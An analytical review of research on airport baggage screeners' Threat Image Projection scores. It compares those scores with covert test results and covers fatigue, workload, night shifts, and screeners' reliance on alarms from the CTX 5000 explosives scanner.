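TIP tests one person doing one part of the job. A covert test with a real gun also tests whether the screener gets a colleague to search the right bag and whether the colleague finds the gun. Covert tests can also include objects that never appear on the X-ray monitor, such as a knife taped to someone's leg, which staff can find only with a metal detector, a body scanner or a pat-down. Some covert tests check the equipment as well. When GAO reviewed TSA's testing, two TSA offices ran tests. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the machines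 and the official procedures, while Security Operations tested only whether screeners followed the procedures.

### Whether high scorers catch more real objects

Buser and colleagues used covert tests from July 2015 to June 2019 in which the auditor hid the item in cabin baggage. For each test, they calculated the screener's TIP hit rate over the half-year before and the half-year after. They fitted a model of how the odds of passing a covert test changed with the TIP hit rate. The model adjusted for the type of item, the complexity of the test, the checkpoint and the type of X-ray machine. It also accounted for most screeners taking more than one test.

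Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the covert tests. The odds of finding it were 1.46 times higher for each standard deviation increase in TIP hit rate.

The paper reports some of its numbers inconsistently. The odds ratio is 1.463 in the results table and 1.481 in the text, but only 1.463 matches the table's coefficient. The number of covert tests is given as both 1,184 and 1,194, and the number of screeners as both 468 and 474. The reported average of 2.53 tests per screener fits 1,184 tests and 468 screeners. These differences are too small to matter, but the counts for each type of item add up to 1,483, which is harder to explain.

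To turn the odds ratio into detection rates, start with the average. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a detection rate of 79 percent means odds of 0.79/0.21, or 3.76. For a screener one standard deviation above or below the average on TIP:

*strong screener: 3.76 × 1.463 = 5.50, and 5.50 / 6.50 = 85 percent*

*weak screener: 3.76 / 1.463 = 2.57, and 2.57 / 3.57 = 72 percent*

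The paper doesn't give the standard deviation in percentage points, but judging by its reliability figures, it was probably between 3 and 6. So a fairly small difference in TIP scores went with a 13-point difference in how often screeners found real objects. The 13-point estimate is rather uncertain, though. The 95 percent range for the odds ratio is about 1.25 to 1.72, which would put the difference between these two screeners at 7 to 18 points.

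The difficulty of the test mattered far more than the screener's TIP score. The airport graded the complexity of its tests, and the model gives these detection rates for a gun at the checkpoint and on the type of machine that it uses as a baseline:

| Screener's TIP hit rate | Least complex tests | Middle level | Most complex tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 76% | 51% | 27% |
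| Average | 82% | 61% | 35% |
| One standard deviation above average | 87% | 69% | 44% |

Going from the least to the most complex tests lowered the odds as much as a fall of more than five standard deviations in TIP hit rate would. The table may exaggerate this effect, because the quality control team graded the difficulty again after the test, when it presumably knew the result, and may have judged an item to be well hidden because a screener missed it.

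### What the association leaves open

A screener who readily stops bags will do well on TIP and also find more of the auditors' items, so the association between the two results could come partly from a readiness to stop bags rather than from skill.

The word "predict" also needs care, because half of the period used for each TIP score came after the covert test. An airport deciding whom to retrain has only past scores. Including the later results could have made the association look weaker or stronger. For example, a screener who failed a covert test might have tried harder for the next few months, raising their TIP score and hiding some of the weakness the test had exposed.

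Monthly scores would be less informative than the study's, which covered about a year. A typical month has 57 events, so luck would account for about half of the variation in monthly scores, and the odds ratio per standard deviation would fall to roughly 1.3.

Even so, TIP is a much better basis than covert tests for judging one person. Suppose a screener faces three covert tests in four years, slightly more than the average in the study. The strong screener from the calculation above would pass all three 61 percent of the time, and the weak one 37 percent of the time. An average screener would fail at least one about half the time. A failed covert test is a good reason to review what happened with the people involved, but poor evidence that they are worse than their colleagues. Covert tests are more useful for checking whether screeners with higher TIP scores also tend to find more real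 objects, because that analysis can combine hundreds of tests.

### Why 90 percent on TIP is not 90 percent of real threats

The average TIP hit rate at the European airport rose past 90 percent during the study, well above the 79 percent for covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90 percent on TIP to detect 90 percent of actual threats. They suggest that TIP may be too easy because some of its images are unrealistic. This fits Riz à Porta and colleagues' findings about threats in nearly empty bags and trays.

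Bag searches could also explain part of the difference. The airport recorded a covert test as a hit only when somebody found the item, while TIP records a hit when the screener presses a button. If screeners stopped 88 percent of the bags containing a test item, and their colleagues found the item in 90 percent of the bags they searched, the covert detection rate would be 79 percent. The searches would then account for the 9-point drop, and the X-ray images would be no harder than those in TIP. The published results don't show how often searches missed the item.

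The 79 percent isn't the share of real attacks that the airport would stop, either. The quality control team decided what the auditors carried and where they hid it, and a harder mix would have lowered the rate. A real attacker might hide a weapon better than any auditor, or much worse. So an airport can't subtract a fixed number of points from a TIP score to get the true detection rate.

Buser and colleagues say that TIP can be used to compare detection performance over time. They didn't test this directly, because their model has no term for the date of the covert test. TIP scores rose over the four years. If covert detection rates rose too, the screeners had probably improved, but if those rates stayed flat, the screeners had more likely become familiar with the TIP images.

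### Mixed results from an American study

An earlier study, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018), found less consistent evidence. To see whether a short tablet test could identify good screeners, the study had TSA officers search 72 simulated X-ray images and tap on any prohibited items. Officers who did better on the test were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint.

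Buser and colleagues report that TIP and covert test results had a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in a second data set, and that the validity of TIP remained unclear.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. If each screener takes one covert test and 79 percent pass, the European odds ratio of 1.46 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15, which is even lower than the correlation of 0.31. It is this low because the result of a single test depends so much on the particular item and bag. Researchers would need more than 300 screeners with one test each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small. A data set with fewer screeners could easily miss it even if TIP worked as well as it did in Europe. But the second result could also mean that TIP scores at those airports had little to do with finding real objects. The European study is the better evidence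 because it is larger, although it covers only one airport.

### What the inspector general's tests can show about TIP

The best-known American covert tests had little to do with X-ray images. In April and May 2015, testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general carried disabled handguns and simulated explosives through checkpoints. They hid the objects on their bodies, as GAO explained in 2016. The tests were meant to show how well the body scanners, the software that interprets the scans and the screeners worked together.

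Because of the failure rates, the department's secretary ordered TSA in June 2015 to revise its procedures and retrain all its screeners. About 98 percent had completed an eight-hour course by the end of September. GAO's public reports don't give the failure rates, and the department classifies the results of TSA's own covert tests. In September 2017, the inspector general reported on another round of tests. GAO says only that these tests identified deficiencies in screener performance.

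Police Magazine (2007) reported some older results. Screeners at Los Angeles missed bomb materials and parts in 75 percent of 70 tests in 2006, and screeners at Chicago O'Hare missed them in 60 percent of 75 tests. Both miss rates are alarming, even though with so few tests each has a margin of error of 10 or 11 points.

A high failure rate in covert tests shows that people can get certain objects past a checkpoint. Excellent TIP scores should not reassure an airport much if testers keep getting through with guns under their clothes. But those failures don't show that the TIP scores are wrong, because TIP doesn't measure whether screeners find guns under people's clothes.

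Tests with items in bags are more relevant, but a high failure rate doesn't show whether TIP can tell good screeners from bad ones. In the most complex European tests, even the strong screener would miss the gun more than half the time, but would find it much more often than the weak one. The failure rate is better evidence against treating the TIP hit rate as the share of real threats screeners catch. If screeners caught 90 percent of projected bombs and 25 percent of similar real ones in similar bags, the projections, the bag searches or both would be badly flawed.

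### When screeners know they are being tested

Covert tests can also be unreliable. In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat its local covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than they had on the local ones, which suggested that the local pass rates had been too high. GAO reported this in 2016 without the classified figures.

TSA already suspected that some screeners knew when a test was coming, because a few airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers whom nobody would recognise. One small airport used new recruits, members of the National Guard, and staff from the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration as testers.

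TSA then redesigned the programme. Local teams continued to do most of the testing, but teams from headquarters visited airports to run some of the same scenarios. If the local tests were sound, the two sets of detection rates should have been similar. GAO compared them using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within TSA's limit, which is secret. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams found lower detection rates in all three half-years, and the difference exceeded the limit for objects both in bags and on the body.

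Screeners passed every local test that GAO's staff watched, but failed numerous tests by the headquarters teams. The staff noticed some likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, which was normal practice there. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag.

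The difference between checkpoints and checked baggage makes sense if the main problem was that screeners recognised the testers, because many people who screen checked bags never see the passenger. GAO didn't test this explanation, and the automatic explosive detection used for checked bags may also have made the results more consistent.

The local tests also varied in difficulty. About 80 teams built their own test items from a standard kit and whatever else they had to buy, so the same scenario could be easier at one airport than at another. The reasons recorded for failures were unreliable too. Testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not taking the procedure seriously enough. The testers GAO spoke to said they tended to choose one by default after ruling out the other two.

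Even a well-run programme tests only the scenarios that someone has chosen. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attacks through the faster lanes for passengers it considers low-risk, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used in fiscal 2017 tested those lanes. Good tests also don't ensure that anyone fixes the problems they reveal. Inspection had submitted nine security weaknesses to a new TSA-wide process since 2015, and by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any of them.

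Inspection's own tests were more careful. Headquarters staff built the test items and hid them in the same way each time. The testers had detailed cover stories and could not return to an airport within a set period. They told the security director only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly once one checkpoint knows. Inspection also chose airports at random and decided in advance which results it would exclude. GAO found that the two reports based on these tests generally met its standards for analysis and reporting.

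These precautions matter for the European result too. If some screeners recognised the auditors, the 79 percent would be too high, and the real difference between TIP and covert performance would be even larger. The effect on the association between the two scores is harder to predict. If everyone was tipped off, differences between screeners would be hidden and TIP would look less valid. But if the same people were good at noticing both auditors and artificial images, TIP would look more valid than it is.

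An airport could check its own TIP scores by comparing covert test results for the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of its screeners. If TIP worked as well there as at the European airport, the higher-scoring half would find about 84 percent of the items and the lower-scoring half about 73 percent. The airport would need around 250 tests in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At the European airport's rate of about 300 tests a year, that would take a little under two years.

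## What the scores revealed about screeners

At one airport, Buser and colleagues found that screeners with higher TIP scores also detected more real objects. That makes the scores useful for studying working conditions as well as individuals. TIP suits this because it records throughout ordinary shifts, including at night and on the busiest mornings. Scores have differed most between individual screeners. Session length, time of day and the room matter much less, except perhaps when bags arrive quickly.

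### How long a screener can search

European rules limit continuous X-ray inspection to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a ten-minute break or moves to another task. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, this limit does not come from research on X-ray images. An airport security expert told them it probably came from vigilance research, in which people watching for simple signals often start to miss them after about 15 minutes. Baggage screeners should be less prone to this because they have to make a decision about every image, and the bag is still there to inspect after a moment's distraction.

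The 2020 laboratory study, summarised in Buser's thesis, found no decline in performance over an hour. Each of 71 professional screeners did two one-hour sessions, one with threats in an eighth of the images and one with threats in half. Some screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and others worked straight through. Sensitivity, measured by *dₐ*, rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then held steady. Breaks made no detectable difference to performance, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress. However, the screeners knew that a miss would harm nobody, and even the lower threat rate was at least three times the rate that airports typically use.

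Field data show that screeners' hit rate falls during a session when they are busy. In 2016 Meuter and Lacherez analysed TIP records from an airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. According to a summary by Buser and colleagues, the hit rate was stable at lower workloads. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so the share of missed threats roughly doubled. Buser's thesis reports a fall of only 2 percentage points, so the size of the later drop is uncertain.

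The 2023 field study tested longer sessions. For four months, 22 screeners inspected cabin baggage for up to 60 minutes at a time in a quiet room near the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The researchers assigned screeners to the groups at random, but analysed only those who completed at least eight sessions. The published model gives these hit rates for the group with long sessions:

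| Images inspected per minute | Early in a session | Late in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

"Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average time into a session, and "low" and "high" are one standard deviation below and above the average workload. The fall in the hit rate at average workload could be due to chance, but the difference between workloads is unlikely to be. The combined effect of time and workload has the wrong sign in the paper's text, but the table of odds ratios is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the hit rate fell. Workload made almost no difference until the screener had been working for a while.

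Overall, the two groups had nearly the same hit rate, 85.5 percent with long sessions and 85.7 percent with short ones. But hit rates within each group had a standard deviation of 7 points, and with so few screeners, the difference has a margin of error of more than 4 points. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, and the average session in the long group lasted 35 minutes. Those still working after 50 minutes probably felt fine, so a compulsory hour might produce a larger decline.

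*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, with 642,035 TIP events from 1,482 screeners over two years at one European airport. Sessions there lasted about 20 minutes. The hit rate, calculated as in the table, fell by 0.6 points during a session at average workload and by 0.8 points at high workload. The researchers had to measure workload as an average over a screener's whole day, which hides short rushes, so they may have underestimated its effect.

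### Why late sessions go worse

In the field study, tired screeners sped up and sent fewer bags to be searched. The decline in their performance was worst when there were many bags to inspect. These results don't fit well with two theories of vigilance. Tired screeners should slow down if attention is a limited resource that gradually runs out, and the decline should be worst with few bags to inspect if the cause is monotony making the mind wander.

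Latscha and colleagues found that as a session went on, screeners spent less time on the images in which they missed a threat, but hardly any less on those in which they found one. They seem to have given up sooner on bags where they had noticed nothing suspicious. Both research teams favour Rubinstein's 2020 theory that people unconsciously shorten their searches to save effort. However, neither airport could supply a proper false alarm rate, so the studies can't show how much of the decline comes from poorer searching and how much from greater reluctance to stop a bag.

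### Whether 20 minutes is the right limit

None of these studies found a sudden drop at 20 minutes. American officers already worked for 30 minutes at a time when Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) at Sandia National Laboratories set out to study the effects of inspecting images for two hours. Buser and colleagues suggest that European airports could allow 30 to 40 minutes if trials at other airports, first in remote rooms and then at checkpoints, confirm their results. Fifteen of the screeners who had worked the long sessions answered a survey, and on average they said that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that 32 minutes was ideal.

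The results fit a time limit that varies with workload better than a longer limit for every workload. There is little sign that screeners need to stop after 20 minutes when few bags are coming through, but the figures from Meuter and Lacherez are a reason to keep that limit when bags are coming quickly.

Buser and colleagues note that only 15 percent of images at their airport came at a high workload, so preventing high workloads would barely change the overall hit rate. But that rate reflects the risk only if every bag is equally likely to contain a bomb. An attacker can choose the busiest hour of the morning, when a long session would do the most harm.

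### Night shifts and quiet rooms

In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (2024), Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues found that screeners on night shifts caught as many projected threats as those on ordinary morning shifts. The study used records of 82,251 TIP events and nearly four million ordinary bags from 1,437 screeners at a European airport. The false alarm rate was 0.31 percentage points higher on shifts that began between midnight and three than on shifts that began between six and eight in the morning, and 0.45 points higher on those that began between three and six. On a lane that handles 200 bags an hour, 0.45 points is about one more unnecessary search an hour.

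This airport could estimate false alarms because it recorded whether each bag search confirmed the screener's suspicion, much as Hofer and Schwaninger proposed in 2005. It also used combined threat images (CTIs) for cabin baggage.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that night work does not compromise security, but their data support a narrower claim. Screeners caught 95 percent of the projected threats, and images that easy may not show whether a tired screener would miss a well-hidden bomb. The screeners had often worked several similar shifts in a row, which may have helped them adapt. In an earlier laboratory study, false alarms rose by 16 percent among non-screeners working a single simulated night shift, compared with 2 percent for the night shifts at this airport.

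Where screeners worked had a small effect on detection. At the airport that Latscha and colleagues studied, the same screeners worked both at the checkpoint and in a remote office. Their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the office. They missed about 13 percent of threats at the checkpoint, so the difference amounts to roughly one in eleven of those misses.

Noise averaged 65 decibels at checkpoints and 32 in remote rooms, but it may not be the main reason screeners had a higher hit rate in the remote rooms. Screeners there were quicker to report the threats they found and slower to pass the bags in which they missed one. People tend to respond this way when they become more willing to report a target. A screener who can't see the queue may worry less about holding it up. Without false alarm rates, nobody can tell how many extra bag searches came with the higher hit rate.

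### The gap between one screener and another

All of these effects look small compared with the differences between screeners. In the model that Latscha and colleagues fitted, a screener one standard deviation below average catches about 80 percent of projected threats, and one who is a standard deviation above average catches about 92 percent. That gap is about ten times the effect of the room. In the field study with long sessions, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as workload, time on task, time of day and date combined. Part of the gap is probably due to some screeners pressing the button more readily than others.

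Latscha and colleagues conclude that airports have more to gain from choosing and training screeners well than from moving them to a quiet room. That is plausible, but whether anyone can close the wide gap between screeners depends on what causes it, and none of the three field studies included a screener's age, ability or years of service in its model. Airports can use TIP to identify which screeners miss more threats, but not why they miss them.

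Selection tests try to find the better screeners before an airport hires them. One example is the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, which measures visual abilities that screeners need. Research on visual abilities and on the tablet test that Mitroff and colleagues used suggests that such tests can predict detection to some extent. TIP scores are an obvious way to check this, but they make a good selection test look worse than it is. Chance variation in either score weakens the correlation between them:

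*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the TIP score)*

Suppose the ability a test measures has a correlation of 0.5 with a screener's true hit rate. If the test has a reliability of 0.9 and the TIP score has a reliability of 0.7, the airport would observe a correlation of 0.40. If it used a single month of TIP results, with a reliability of about 0.5, it would observe 0.34. The airport also has no TIP scores for the applicants it rejected. If it hired only people who did well on the test, their test results would differ less, which would usually lower the correlation further.

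### Training, experience and familiar images

Many airports train screeners with software such as X-Ray Tutor, which becomes harder as the screener improves. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* examines how performance in searching X-ray images improves with computer-based training. Screeners also gain work experience during a year of training, so to isolate the software's effect, an airport would need to compare screeners with the same experience but different amounts of training. TIP scores may also rise because screeners come to recognize the images in the library, as may have happened with the four-year rise in hit rates.

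In the 2023 field study, the hit rate of the group with long sessions rose over the four months, while the other group's did not. Practice may explain this, because the long-session group saw more projected threats, an average of 287 per screener compared with 175. These screeners may have learned from the extra practice or come to recognise more of the images. The researchers attribute the changes during the study to the season, as passengers pack differently in January and May, but the season should have affected both groups because they screened bags from the same checkpoint in the same months. The uncertainty is large enough that the two groups might not really have differed.

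Airports could use images they already plan to add to test whether screeners improve because they become familiar with the images. Suppose an airport prepares 200 new threat images, adds 100 chosen at random now, and adds the other 100 next year. If screeners do better on the second hundred when they first appear than they did on the first hundred a year earlier, familiarity with those particular images can't be the reason. If they improve only on the images that have been in the library all year, familiarity is the more likely explanation. The airport would have to keep its insertion rate the same and compare the same screeners in the same season.

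### How bags and seasons change the score

A hit rate depends on what passengers pack as well as on the viewing angle of the threat. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* describes an experiment in which some participants inspected bags with laptops inside and others inspected the bags and laptops separately. Detection was much worse when the laptops stayed in the bags. Motion imaging helped slightly, but not nearly enough to make up for the difference.

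The paper reports an effect size of 2.0 for both packing and motion imaging, but the measure it uses cannot exceed 1. The paper's other statistics imply that packing accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in scores left after removing the effect of motion imaging, and that motion imaging accounted for about 6 percent of the variation left after removing the effect of packing.

Seasonal changes in baggage may affect TIP scores in a similar way. Latscha and colleagues found a checkpoint hit rate of about 86 percent in July and August and 88 percent in November and December. That difference is nearly twice the benefit of the remote room. They included season in their model because baggage changes over the year, but they did not measure what was in the bags, so something else about the summer could be responsible. Either way, an airport should compare a screener's summer score with colleagues'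 summer scores rather than with the screener's own December score.

### What a classroom test would have shown

An airport could have learned much of this without TIP. A classroom test is better for studying what makes an image hard, because researchers can put the same knife into the same bag at different angles. It is also better for measuring differences in ability, because every screener sees the same images and the harmless bags give a proper false alarm rate. For training, a classroom test can use threats outside the TIP library, which avoids much of the familiarity problem.

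TIP's advantage is that it measures how people search during ordinary work, while real passengers wait and might miss their flights. The hour-long laboratory test found no decline in performance, and an airport that relied on it alone might have extended every session. Only field data showed that busy screeners did worse as the session went on. A laboratory could also impose a fast pace, but researchers would first need to know what pace is realistic and whether people respond to it the same way when a missed bomb could kill someone.

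TIP also makes small effects easier to detect. Researchers would need about 13,000 TIP events in each of two rooms, or 26,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.14 points between them. The airport in the four-year study recorded that total in about a month. Collecting as many responses in a classroom would take about 175 sessions of 150 threats, each lasting at least an hour.

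### A small group of researchers and airports

Adrian Schwaninger and Yanik Sterchi co-wrote all three field studies in this section, as well as the 2020 laboratory study and the 2025 study of reliability. One Swiss National Science Foundation grant supported the three field studies. CASRA, a Zurich research centre where both men also work, lists the 2025 study and the latest artifact experiment among its publications. The two men generally use careful methods and often point out the weaknesses of their own data. But if they share a mistaken assumption about TIP, it could affect most of the published evidence.

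The workload finding is the best supported because Meuter and Lacherez, who are outside this group, had already reported it from a different set of airport records. The findings on night shifts and remote rooms each come from a single airport.

It is hard to tell how many airports were studied because the papers don't name them. The two largest field studies both had well over a thousand screeners, so they could describe the same airport at different times. The study with long sessions had a workforce of only about 100. Results from large European airports with networked X-ray machines may not apply to a small airport where the same few people do every job.

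Outsiders can't check the analyses either. Latscha and colleagues describe their data as confidential, and Riz à Porta and colleagues did not have permission to share theirs. Even the researchers in the night-shift study did not get the screeners' working hours from the airport, so they had to infer each shift from the first and last activity at the monitor. After further exclusions, they used about half of the original records.

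Readers can still catch some mistakes from the published numbers. In the remote-room study, the odds of a hit were 1.109 times as high in the office as at the checkpoint, but the printed 95 percent range of 0.984 to 0.998 doesn't include that figure. The same table gives an identical range for another effect, so someone probably copied it by accident. The coefficient and standard error give a range of 1.09 to 1.13. A mistake in preparing the data would be much harder to notice without the airport's records.

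## Testing screeners who review a machine's alarms

The screeners described so far mostly searched each image by themselves. Software can also analyse the image first and mark anything that could be an explosive, leaving a person to decide whether the alarm is right. CASRA calls this standard for hold baggage and increasingly common for cabin baggage. CASRA, whose list of publications runs to 2025, describes software that recognises guns and knives by their shape as only now becoming available.

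A screener working with such software can dismiss a correct alarm, confirm a false one, or miss a bomb that the software never marked. An ordinary hit rate doesn't distinguish these errors. Operators of the CTX 5000, the first explosives scanner the FAA had certified, faced this problem, and in 1996 the agency planned a trial of TIP on the machine.

### How the scanner and the screener share the decision

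*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a scanner that takes X-ray and CT images of a checked bag and uses software to look for explosives. If the software finds nothing, it clears the bag and no screener looks at the images. If it finds a possible explosive, a screener sees the images with an outline around the suspicious region, along with the object's density and mass. The screener then either clears the bag or declares it suspect, and suspect bags go through further checks.

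Because the screener sees only the bags that the machine has flagged, the performance of the whole system is a product:

*system hit rate = machine's hit rate × screener's hit rate on flagged bags*

*system false alarm rate = machine's false alarm rate × screener's false alarm rate on flagged bags*

The machine's true rates are classified, but suppose it flags 90 percent of bombs and 20 percent of harmless bags. If the screener then stops 85 percent of the flagged bombs and 10 percent of the flagged harmless bags, together they catch 76.5 percent of bombs and stop 2 percent of harmless bags. The machine alone would catch more bombs, but staff would have to search about a fifth of all luggage by hand. The screener is there to reduce searches and can only lower the detection rate.

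Cormier and Fobes therefore set a basic test: the screener must declare flagged bombs suspect more often than flagged harmless bags. A screener who tossed a coin for each flagged bag would cut the system's false alarm rate from 20 to 10 percent, which might look useful, but would also cut its hit rate from 90 to 45 percent.

### What the FAA planned to test

The plan's main questions were whether TIP would keep screeners vigilant over a shift and over several weeks without delaying baggage, and whether staff could use it easily. The FAA also wanted to know whether separate tests, taken while the scanner was not processing luggage, were a valid measure of individual screeners.

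TIP on the CTX 5000 used combined threat images (CTIs), which show whole invented bags, each with its own machine alarm. In the pilot, 80 percent of them contained a bomb and the rest were harmless bags with false alarms. The pilot was to involve four experienced screeners in San Francisco, who would see an average of one test image for every 75 bags in the first two weeks and fewer after that. In the fourth week, they would look at 16 test images, half of which they had seen in the first week, and say which they remembered.

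The main trial was to follow 10 to 15 newly trained screeners in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila:

| Stage | What the screeners would do |
|---|---|
| Days 1–2 | Work without TIP |
| Day 3 | Judge 15 correct and 15 false alarms in a separate test |
| Days 4–14 | Work with about five test images a day |
| Day 15 | Take a second test of the same size with new images |
| The next two months | Work with about two test images a day |

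Screeners who review only the machine's alarms would see tests much more often than a rate of one test image in 75 bags suggests. If the machine flagged 20 percent of harmless bags, 75 bags would produce about 15 false alarms. One in every 16 images on the monitor would then be a test, and about 5 percent of the images would show a bomb.

The harmless test images also provided a check on realism. Nearly all real alarms are false, so screeners should declare inserted false alarms suspect about as often as real alarms. If they did so more often, something about the images probably revealed that they were inserted. An airport that inserts only images of bombs can't make this comparison because it has no real bombs to compare them with.

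The trial was less well designed to show whether TIP works. It had no group of screeners working without TIP, and the minimum standard was that screeners did roughly as well on the second test as on the first. New screeners might improve in two weeks just from practice, so they could meet that standard even if TIP didn't help. The separate tests were also short. If a screener caught 80 percent of 15 bombs, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Cormier and Fobes warned against generalising from so few screeners and airports.

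They scheduled the final report for May 1997, but no published results seem to have followed. The FAA's *Highly Successful Research* (1998) describes how the manufacturer, InVision Technologies, added TIP to the scanner, using images of more than 300 bags packed with realistic explosive devices, but doesn't say how screeners performed. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) mentions a 2000 FAA evaluation that found TIP useful as an additional way to measure screeners, but that finding was about TIP in general.

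### Correct alarms that screeners dismissed

*Bulk Explosives Detection*, a chapter of a 1999 National Research Council report, summarises results from a separate FAA demonstration of the CTX 5000 at the same three airports. In San Francisco, the machine's detection rate was 102 percent of the certification standard, close to the 106 percent it achieved in the laboratory. But the overall detection rate was measurably lower once screeners had resolved the alarms. Blind tests in San Francisco and Atlanta showed the same tendency. The size of the drop is not public.

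The machine also raised more false alarms than in the FAA's certification tests, partly because the test bags lacked food, liquids and other things that passengers pack. The chapter says the rate in San Francisco was 113 to 150 percent higher than the standard, but elsewhere describes a 50 percent increase, so the rate was probably 113 to 150 percent of the standard. Screeners took an average of 50 seconds to resolve an alarm in the first round of tests.

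The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress in March 1999 that his own testers had seen the same failure. In a high percentage of tests with explosives detection equipment, operators did not identify the threat or did not look for it. Some could not use the machine properly to resolve an alarm, and others did not search the bag thoroughly enough. The FAA kept the full audit secret, so the exact percentage is unknown.

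A member of the FAA's covert testing team later alleged that managers had made the CTX look better by warning local officials before tests. The inspector general confirmed that the warnings began in August 1999, but found that failure rates were slightly higher afterwards. The managers said they gave the warnings because testers had been arriving to find the machines out of service or without a trained operator.

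*Human Factors* (1999), another chapter of the same National Research Council report, describes the certification process as the most serious problem, because the FAA certified the machine without the person who would operate it. The test counted an alarm as a detection even if a harmless object in the bag, rather than the bomb, had set it off. In an airport, a screener might correctly recognise that object as a block of cheese and clear the bag with the bomb still inside. The National Research Council therefore says screeners must search the rest of the image even after explaining an alarm. A terrorist could also pack something that sets off an alarm to distract the screener from a smaller bomb.

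By October 2001, the FAA had installed TIP on every CTX machine but still hadn't decided what share of threats a screener should detect (Mead, 2001, *Deployment and Use of Security Technology*).

The scores would have been a poor basis for such a standard. *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (Stefani, 1999) describes how operators at one airport used loosely guarded passwords to change the TIP settings. TIP was supposed to insert an image about once every 50 bags, with a large random variation, but the operators set it to once every three bags with no variation, so they could predict exactly when a test would appear. Auditors found unauthorised access to the settings at 5 of 12 airports. The FAA agreed not to rely on the data until its controls had worked for some time.

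Even valid scores would have accumulated slowly. In the last quarter of 1998, the average machine scanned 223 bags a day, although it was certified for 225 an hour. At one test image per 100 bags, which the FAA described as typical, a machine would produce about two TIP events a day. A screener working alone on that machine would need more than 70 days to reach 159 events, the number that gave a reliability of 0.8 in the first half-year of the study by Buser and colleagues.

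### What false alarms do to correct ones

People who get many false alarms may start ignoring correct alarms too, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested this in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. They had 122 airport screeners inspect simulated cabin baggage with the help of an explosives detection system, and varied how reliable the system was.

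Huegli (2021) defines compliance as the degree to which people act in accordance with an alarm. The screeners' compliance depended on the share of alarms that were correct. In one condition, the system flagged 20 percent of harmless bags and only 30 percent of its alarms were correct. Screeners in that condition ignored about half of the correct alarms for bombs that were hard to see.

Screeners most need help with these bombs. When they did well unaided, they were confident and the system added little. A system that was good at telling bombs from harmless objects helped them a great deal when they did worse unaided, provided they acted on its alarms. Huegli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond if fewer than half the alarms are correct.

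At airports the share is far lower than that. It depends on the prevalence of bombs, *p*, as well as on the machine's hit rate, *H*, and false alarm rate, *F*:

*share of alarms that are correct = p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)*

If the machine flags 90 percent of bags with bombs (*H*) and 20 percent of harmless bags (*F*), about 9 percent of bags would have to contain a bomb for 30 percent of alarms to be correct. Without TIP, almost every alarm at an airport is false. If TIP adds one flagged bomb image for every 100 real bags, the machine raises 20 false alarms for each inserted bomb, so about 5 percent of alarms are correct. Raising this to half would take 20 inserted bombs per 100 real bags, and no airport would have time to screen that many.

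Compliance at an airport could therefore be even worse than in the experiment. But the CTX procedure requires the screener to examine and decide on every flagged bag, whereas a cabin screener might glance past a mark. Screeners may also take an alarm more seriously when real passengers are about to board.

A TIP score on flagged bombs depends partly on the machine. If a software update halves the number of false alarms, screeners may trust the alarms more, and their hit rate could rise even though they are no better at recognising bombs. Scores from airports with different detection software would be hard to compare for the same reason.

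Screeners could also trust the machine too much and relax when it doesn't raise an alarm. Measuring how often they comply with alarms wouldn't detect this error. Relaxing a little would be reasonable, because with the same invented rates, the absence of an alarm cuts the odds of a bomb to an eighth of what they were. But at a checkpoint where a person looks at every bag, one of the main reasons for having that person is to catch the bombs that the machine misses.

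CASRA lists two later studies. In 2022, the same three researchers examined how the benefits of decision support depend on task difficulty. In 2025, Huegli, Schwaninger and two other colleagues examined the effects of false alarms and miscues. A miscue is a mark on the wrong part of the bag, much like the alarm that counted as a success in the FAA's certification test.

### Choosing which of the machine's errors to test

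An airport that wants to test screeners who work with detection software has to decide whether each inserted image will carry an alarm:

| Inserted image | What it tests | Could the CTX 5000 trial present it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb with an alarm | Whether the screener confirms a correct alarm | Yes |
| Harmless bag with an alarm | Whether the screener overrules a false alarm | Yes |
| Bomb without an alarm | Whether the screener catches what the machine missed | No, because screeners saw only flagged bags |

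A screener could get a perfect hit rate on flagged bombs by confirming every alarm. Adding harmless bags with alarms would expose this. But a screener who judges alarms well could still ignore the rest of the image, and only bombs without alarms would reveal that.

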